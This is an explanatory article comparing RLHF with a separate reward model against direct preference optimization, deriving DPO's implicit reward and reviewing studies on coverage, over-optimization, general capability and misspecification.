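# Unified and separate reward models in preference training of language models

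## Preference data, reward models and the two questions

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people preferred, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a large part of the web. There are two main methods of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate network, called a reward model, on the comparisons, and then train the answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods unify the two in one network, which learns directly from the comparisons and whose own probabilities also serve as the reward.

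Preference training is one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides that training into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions at all. Preference tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Reinforcement learning then uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

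### Policies and preference pairs

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt *x* the model defines a probability distribution over answers *y*, written π(*y*|*x*). Researchers in reinforcement learning call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and they use the same word for a language model, treating the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the action.

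Lambert illustrates how much the later stages of training change a policy. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, answered in two sentences.

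A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer reads "Three or four days, if you cooled it quickly. Reheat it until it steams." The other reads "Ages. Just smell it." A labeller chooses the first. Tülu 3 used about a million such pairs.

Developers collect comparisons instead of just good answers partly because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Qualities like tone or harmlessness also rarely have a single correct example to copy.

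Each preference label carries very little information. Liu and colleagues use a real pair of answers to a user's question about the South African president, taken from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer. It was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

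### From comparisons to a score

To learn from such labels, a developer needs a link between a score for each answer and the chance that a person picks it. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward, the hidden score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Then the chance that people prefer the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ is

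$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the careful rice answer has a reward of 2 and the careless one a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives the careful answer an 82% chance of being preferred. Equal rewards give 50%. Adding ten to both rewards does not change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt, and the derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

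The model also assumes that one hidden score explains every labeller's choices. Liu and colleagues stress that real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward. If half the labellers prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, Bradley–Terry scores the two about equally, and the scores don't show that the labellers are split.

### The standard pipeline

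OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for RLHF in 2022, with three steps.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers, around 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe. The model learns to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining but on much more selective text. Developers then freeze a copy of the resulting model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure all later change against it.

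Next they train the separate reward model. They usually take the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that predicts tokens, and put in a small layer that produces a single number. Both answers of every pair go through this network, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This loss is about 0.20 for the rice pair, which has a gap of 1.5 in the right direction. If the same gap were in the wrong direction, the loss would be about 1.70, so training changes the network most in response to pairs scored in the wrong order. Lambert notes that most teams go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. After training, the reward model can score any answer, including answers no labeller saw.

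The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can shift the policy's probabilities. PPO also trains another network, the value function, to predict the score, so that the update depends on whether an answer did better or worse than expected. It therefore needs four networks at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value function and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

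What the policy maximizes in this last step is the reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner expectation is the average reward of the policy's answers to prompts from the training set *D*. The other term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio π(*y*|*x*) / $\pi_{\text{ref}}$(*y*|*x*). If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a certain answer, the logarithm for that answer is log 10, about 2.3, so about 2.3β is subtracted from its reward. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference policy, even when moving further would earn more reward.

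The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and an unconstrained policy will learn to exploit its errors, which researchers call over-optimization. The penalty also gives some protection to abilities from pretraining that the reward model doesn't measure. But the formula measures divergence only on the training prompts, so if none of them resembles a question about tax law, nothing in the objective directly keeps the model's answers about tax law from changing. Lambert reports that many teams training models to reason on checkable problems have removed the penalty entirely.

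Direct preference methods skip the middle step and train the policy on the preference pairs right after supervised fine-tuning. In the basic version, training needs no reward model, value function or newly generated answers. DPO, which appeared in May 2023, rearranges the penalized objective so that the reward of an answer becomes β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that reward modelling does not disappear, because this log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. DPO takes little compute and is easy to set up, and Lambert counts Meta's Llama 3 Instruct among the many well-known models that have used it or a variant.

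### Three differences that usually travel together

PPO and DPO differ in where they keep the reward, which answers they learn from and what loss they use, so if PPO wins a comparison, any of the three could be the reason. PPO uses a separate reward network, whereas DPO's reward is part of the policy itself. PPO learns from on-policy answers, which are sampled from the model as it trains. DPO in its basic form learns from offline answers, which were collected beforehand, often from other models or from people. PPO's loss weights each answer by its score, while DPO's is contrastive, meaning that it pushes the two answers of a pair apart.

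| Set-up | Where the reward is stored | Whose answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO with a reward model | Separate network | The policy's own, fresh | Score-weighted |
| DPO in its basic form | The policy | Collected beforehand | Contrastive |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Separate network picks the pairs; the policy also holds an implicit reward | The policy's own, fresh | Contrastive |

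Even recent work commonly changes the loss and the age of the answers together. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), for example, uses DPO to study training on old answers and GRPO to study training on fresh ones. This is sensible for a paper about annotation budgets, but a difference in results could come from the loss as easily as from the answers.

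Some experiments separate these differences. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the answers. On four public datasets, the on-policy runs generally beat the offline runs at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, and their best results were also higher. The loss cannot explain that gap, but where the reward is stored might explain at least part of it, because the new answers needed labels, and Tang and colleagues got those from a separate preference model trained on the same pairs.

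In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta started every chat run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same separate reward model. They scored the runs on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. The starting model had a win rate of 27.3%. Training with the DPO loss raised it to 53.2% when answers were sampled once, before training, and to 83.1% when they were sampled afresh at every step. GRPO reached 75.2%. In this experiment, DPO's apparent weakness came mostly from using answers sampled before training. Because every run used the reward model, we cannot tell from this experiment how much a separate reward model helps.

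Model size can also change how methods rank. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports different rankings for models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so a result from a single size may not hold at others.

### General capability

General capability here means scores on benchmarks for tasks outside the preference training. For a model trained on chat preferences, these benchmarks might test mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. Researchers run them before and after training, and call a loss of earlier ability "forgetting".

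Whether preference training appears to improve a model can depend on the benchmark. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model with online DPO on chat prompts alone. Its score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 27.8 to 50.4, but its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on chat and mathematics together, the model reached 57.1 on Arena-Hard and 57.3% on MATH500, so the DPO loss does not inevitably cause the drop in mathematics. Chat benchmarks measure something close to what preference training rewards, so a gain on them is poor evidence that a model has kept its other abilities.

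Using a separate reward model does not guarantee that a language model keeps its other abilities either. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PPO training in early RLHF work lowered scores on some public language tests, and that losses persisted even when developers mixed in further pretraining updates. Lambert is more optimistic about reinforcement learning in general. He cites the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, which used only mathematics prompts and preserved the model's abilities across a broad set of tasks. However, its rewards came from checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about learned reward models.

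### Two senses of "own judgment"

A model's "own judgment" can mean two abilities. Evaluative judgment is the ability to tell a better answer from a worse one. Discretionary judgment is the ability to act well when the preference labels don't cover the case, conflict or are mistaken.

Evaluative judgment is fairly easy to test. Researchers take pairs of answers that the model has not seen, with labels they trust, and count how often it ranks the better answer higher. The test works for a separate reward model and also for a policy, through its implicit reward.

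Discretionary judgment is harder to measure. The person asking about the rice might add that it is for her father, who has just had an organ transplant. If no pair in the training set covers that case, a model that repeats "three or four days" agrees perfectly with the labels but may still give her bad advice. And if a careless labeller had preferred "Just smell it", agreement with that label would count against the model. Researchers therefore can't use the labels to measure discretion. They have to test the model on such cases and judge its answers by a standard from outside the preference data.

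Skill at ranking answers also doesn't guarantee skill at writing them. Tang and colleagues found that their offline policies were better than the on-policy ones at picking the preferred answer of a pair, but wrote worse answers. Across their experiments, the two skills were only weakly correlated. They judged the written answers with another preference model, on the same kinds of task as in training, and those tasks are still quite different from a case like the transplant patient's rice.

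Putting the reward inside the policy raises two questions. The first is whether training a model directly on preference pairs preserves its general capability as well as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model does. The second is whether direct training limits the model's use of its own judgment, either in ranking answers or in acting where the labels give no guidance.

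## How direct preference optimization puts the reward inside the policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the penalized objective that PPO maximizes, the reward minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula in terms of the reward, which can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy. The paper uses this second formula to fit the policy to the comparisons with the loss that normally trains a reward model.

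### The best policy for a known reward

Take one prompt *x* and suppose we know the reward of every possible answer. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's answers, just as the expected reward is, so the two parts of the objective merge into a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since *r*/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), everything then fits inside one logarithm:

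$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\Big]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression under the line. The only obstacle is that the values under the line don't add up to 1 over all answers, so they are not probabilities. Their sum is

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

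and dividing by it makes them a proper distribution. The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus log *Z*(*x*), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the distribution itself:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

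The best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose, unrealistically, that only three answers to the question about cooked rice exist, and set β to 1.

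| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ages. Just smell it." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| "A few days." | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| "Three or four days, if you cooled it quickly…" | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to *Z* = 2.793, and dividing each entry by *Z* gives the optimal policy. The last column is the log of the ratio of the optimal probability to the reference probability.

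The optimal policy still gives the careless answer a probability of 18%, because removing that answer would increase the divergence penalty by more than it increased the reward. A policy that always wrote the careful answer would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2), about 1.61, for a total of 0.39. That is worse than not training, since the reference policy has a reward of 0.70 and no penalty. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a total of 1.03.

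### From the policy back to the reward

Researchers knew this formula before 2023 but could make little direct use of it, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 answers of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\Big(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)$$

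In each row of the table, the log ratio is 1.03 below the reward, and 1.03 is log *Z*. The log ratios therefore equal the rewards up to a constant that all answers to the prompt share.

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r|x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\Big)$$

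The log ratios of the careful and careless answers differ by 0.97 + 1.03 = 2, and σ(2) is 88%. The original rewards of 2 and 0 also differ by 2, so they give the same probability.

Up to here the argument has assumed a known reward. In practice a developer knows neither the reward nor the optimal policy, and has only labels. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the formula has the optimal policy, and adjusts its parameters θ until the formula gives high probability to the choices that labellers made. The loss is

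$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r)\big],\qquad \hat r_c=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}$$

Here $\hat r_r$ is the same expression for the rejected answer. This is the reward model's loss from the standard pipeline, except that the implicit reward, β times the log ratio, replaces the reward model's score.

For each pair of answers, training requires the log-probability of each answer under both the policy and the reference policy. The remaining calculation is subtraction and a logistic function, which take a few lines of code. Because the reference policy never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

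The value of β determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to fit a label. With β = 1, a preference of 88% needs a log-ratio gap of 2, so training must make the chosen answer about seven times as likely, relative to the rejected one, as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, the gap must be 20, a factor of nearly 500 million. Spread over a 200-token answer, that is a change of about 10% per token.

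Results are sensitive to the value of β. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with several values of β and scored it on AlpacaEval 2. The score was 7.6 before training, 14.0 with β = 0.1, 16.3 with β = 0.01 and 12.4 with β = 0.005. A Tülu 2 model of the same size degenerated completely at the lowest value.

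### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training moves the other way. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,(g_c-g_r)\big]$$

The second bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down. The logistic factor in front of it scales this update, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair has a weight of 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if the chosen answer's is higher by 2.

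The weights also determine where training settles. Suppose 88% of labellers choose the careful rice answer over the careless one. Once the implicit rewards differ by 2, each majority label has a weight of 0.12 and each minority label has a weight of 0.88. The total pushes from the two groups then cancel, and the policy stops changing.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts broke down after a word or short phrase into dozens of repetitions of "when". Because a log-probability can fall without limit, training without the weight keeps lowering that of the rejected answer long after the pair is in the right order, whereas DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the two answers grows.

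### Scoring an answer with the trained policy

After training, the policy can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that other models or people wrote. A developer adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens under the policy, subtracts the same sum under the reference policy, and multiplies the difference by β to get the implicit reward. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −50 under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.8. A second answer to the same prompt, with log-probabilities of −33 and −30, has an implicit reward of −0.3. The gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance that people prefer the first answer.

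The policy is nonetheless far more likely to write the second answer, since −33 is much higher than −42. The implicit reward measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, and a good answer that started out very unlikely may remain unlikely. In a Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, Liu, Liu and Cohan found that the log ratio ranked 76.3% of labelled pairs correctly, while the policy's raw probability ranked only 46.2% correctly, slightly worse than chance. Anyone using a DPO model as a judge therefore has to keep the reference policy too.

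A conventional reward model gives one score to a complete answer, while the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and so also gives a score to each token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tested these token scores on a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, whose poster had been offered an entry-level job at $38,000. They changed the summary to say $250,000 and "management position", then computed the implicit reward of every token under a model trained with DPO. The scores changed clearly at the two false statements and barely elsewhere, although the training labels compared only whole summaries. The researchers presented this single example as a reason for larger studies.

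They also showed that searching for the policy's most probable answer amounts to searching for an answer with a high reward, adjusted for its probability under the reference policy. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised win rates by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they took as a sign of over-optimization.

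### SimPO, a variant without a reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected to the mismatch between the log ratio, which DPO trains, and the probability, which governs what the model writes. In their experiments, among training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half were in the wrong order by average log-probability per token. SimPO uses that average as the reward and drops the reference policy:

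$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Starting from a Mistral 7B model, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 15.1% for DPO. Without the division by length, SimPO reached only 11.9%, below DPO, and tended to write long, repetitive text. With γ set to zero, it reached 16.8%.

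SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. It has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, but Meng and colleagues found that a low learning rate and varied training data kept it close. They warn that, in principle, the policy could still degenerate while reaching a low loss.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, later derived the core of SimPO by the same cancellation of *Z*(*x*). They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The derivation does not yield the division by length or the margin, which they describe as practical additions. When they used the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning on fresh answers, training often over-optimized. They suggest that SimPO's fixed dataset and margin partly make up for the missing reference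 policy.

### The case for putting both in one network

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's reward, which has to be a log ratio of two language models, can express any preferences that a reward function can. For any reward function, β times the log ratio of its optimal policy to the reference policy equals the original reward minus β log *Z*(*x*). Because this term depends only on the prompt, subtracting it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. The proof requires only that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) contains the converse, that a policy is always the optimum of the penalized objective for its own implicit reward.

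Rafailov and colleagues summed this up as training "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". The theorem covers which rewards a log ratio can express, but not which reward a particular network will learn from a limited set of pairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also prove, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the two methods can have different solutions when the reference policy leans too strongly towards rejected answers.

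In practice, DPO avoids generating answers during training, which is slow, and it uses two networks instead of PPO's four, or only one if the developer has stored the reference policy's log-probabilities. PPO's updates also tend to be noisy, which Rafailov and colleagues traced partly to the term β log *Z*(*x*). This term does not change the best policy, but PPO has to approximate it, usually with its value function, to keep the updates steady. DPO's reward already has the term subtracted.

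The standard pipeline also fits two models in sequence, first the reward model and then the policy. If the reward model is too small or too briefly trained to capture a pattern in the comparisons, the policy will never learn that pattern, however well the reinforcement learning works. DPO has no separate reward model that can underfit in this way. Its policy can still fit the comparisons badly, so DPO offers less advantage to a developer who already has a large and accurate reward model.

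Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model is learned entirely from the preference data, so it can lose information from that data but cannot add any, and neither can sampling new answers from the policy. They note that the two-stage procedure nevertheless gives the strongest results, although this reasoning favors training the policy directly. The explanation they found best supported is that, for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than writing one. If so, a simple reward model is easy to learn from the preference pairs, and it helps by narrowing reinforcement learning's search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

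### The 2023 experiments and what they left open

The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. Both methods have the same objective, so DPO was better at optimizing it in this case.

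For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero. Temperature controls the randomness of token choice, and zero was PPO's best setting. In a separate test, human judges preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other, roughly two times in three.

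The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence against PPO. The team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned base model, so they compared DPO with a substitute, which was to sample 128 answers and keep the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better and used a fraction of the compute per answer.

Lambert recalls that many groups were failing to reproduce RLHF in the open when the DPO paper came out, and that finding good data and settings for DPO took until autumn 2023. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular. Developers still used it in late 2025, for example in Olmo 3 and, combined with another loss, in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Lambert now thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

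Rafailov and colleagues left several questions open, including how a DPO policy behaves on inputs unlike its training data. In their one test of this, they gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarize. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, while PPO's did so 26% of the time, although PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. They called this initial evidence, and it covers only the answers a policy writes. A policy's ability to judge unfamiliar answers could differ. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that separate preference models classify newly generated answers more accurately than the implicit preference model.

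They also asked whether a DPO policy could label its own answers to new prompts, and whether a slight drop in dialogue performance late in training was over-optimization. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) later studied the first question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization in DPO and two related methods, at sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, so removing the separate reward model does not solve that problem. A year after the original paper, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues wrote that whether training with or without a separate reward model gives the better policy "remains largely an open or empirical question".

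## When the two methods stop giving the same result

In the derivation, DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model have the same ideal solution if four conditions hold. People's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons must cover every answer the policy might give, there must be enough comparisons, and the policy must be able to represent the optimum for any reward the reward model could learn. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that this is demanding, because the implicit reward has to match the true reward on every answer, whereas supervised training can at best make it accurate on average over answers like those in the data.

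### Preferences that no single score explains

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning on those scores leaves the policy unchanged. DPO fits the same formula to the same comparisons and also leaves the policy unchanged.

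Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, both methods arrive at the same reward if the reward model and the implicit reward can express the same functions. The proof does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Real labellers certainly depart from that model, but that alone makes both methods wrong in the same way, so it is no reason to choose one over the other.

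### Answers that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, constructed a case with one prompt and three answers. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C, which could be a page of gibberish. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which A beats B. If the trained policy gives A the probability *a* and B the probability *b*, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

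$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss has its lowest value, zero, whenever *b* is zero and *a* is not. A policy that always writes A has zero loss, but so does one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, because the loss doesn't include the probability of C.

PPO cannot reach the second policy. PPO's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), and C's reference probability is zero, so C's probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find from a reward model fitted to the data also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

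The example depends heavily on that exact zero, but real language models give every sequence of tokens some probability. If the reference policy wrote C once in a thousand times, PPO could also train a policy that writes it 90% of the time. The reward model would only have to score C above A by about 8.4β, which is 0.84 when β is 0.1. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models make such errors and trace both failures to the narrow coverage of the comparisons.

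Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts, eight possible answers and small neural networks. DPO and the reward model both overvalued some answers that were missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept these answers unlikely, which they attribute to its KL penalty. PPO computes this penalty on answers the policy writes during training, so the penalty grows if the policy drifts towards strange answers, while DPO evaluates only the answers in its dataset.

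Song and colleagues found the three-answer example too lenient on PPO's side. If annotators always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap between them, and the example lets the learned reward be wrong about C by any amount. In their own version, the true rewards are finite and the implicit reward is almost right for A and B. If it is too low by 0.01 on both and β is 0.1, the policy gives A and B about 90.5% of their optimal probabilities. Those optimal probabilities add up to 1, so the remaining 9.5% goes to C. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, because the reference policy gives C zero probability.

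They use this to show that DPO has a performance guarantee only under "global coverage", meaning that no policy the network could represent makes any answer more than *C* times as likely as the reference policy does. RLHF needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. Developers routinely clip or normalize those scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no similar bound.

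For a real language model, both guarantees are very weak. Among the roughly 10^470 answers of 100 tokens, some have a reference probability of 10^−470 or less, so *C* is at least 10^470 if the network could learn to write one of them reliably. RLHF can diverge by up to twice the largest score divided by β. With scores up to 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20, which allows a policy that always writes an answer the reference policy writes once in 500 million attempts. The theory gives a reason to expect RLHF to stray less, but it doesn't predict how much less.

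Song and colleagues propose a remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), that keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 under DPO to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. That was still below the win rate PPO had reached in earlier work. At least part of DPO's coverage problem therefore comes from the lack of fresh samples, which a developer can supply without training a separate reward model.

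Labelling the fresh answers helps further. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO in rounds, where each round collects comparisons of the current policy's answers. Every round brings the policy closer to the optimum, so the next comparisons are more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε), while any method that has only comparisons of the reference policy's answers needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 5 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

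The slower rate also applies to RLHF with a reward model trained once, because the fresh answers get scores but no new labels. This is one of the clearest theoretical results in favour of a unified design. The result assumes a simple family of policies and a source of labels that follows the true preferences exactly, whereas in practice the labels for fresh answers usually come from another model.

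### When a network cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately, but in a real network the same parameters affect many answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make the policy worse after DPO than before it, even with unlimited, correctly labelled data and a reference policy that covers every answer.

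In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has one adjustable parameter, which multiplies A's weight by some factor and divides B's by the same factor. Almost all the comparisons are between A and C, and A usually wins, so DPO raises A's probability. Because of the shared parameter, this also lowers the probability of B, the best answer. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

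| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A against B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true rewards | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

DPO's result depends on which pairs people compared. With unlimited data, a separate reward model that can score each answer freely avoids this problem, because even rare comparisons are enough to rank B above A. Reinforcement learning can then find the best compromise the policy allows.

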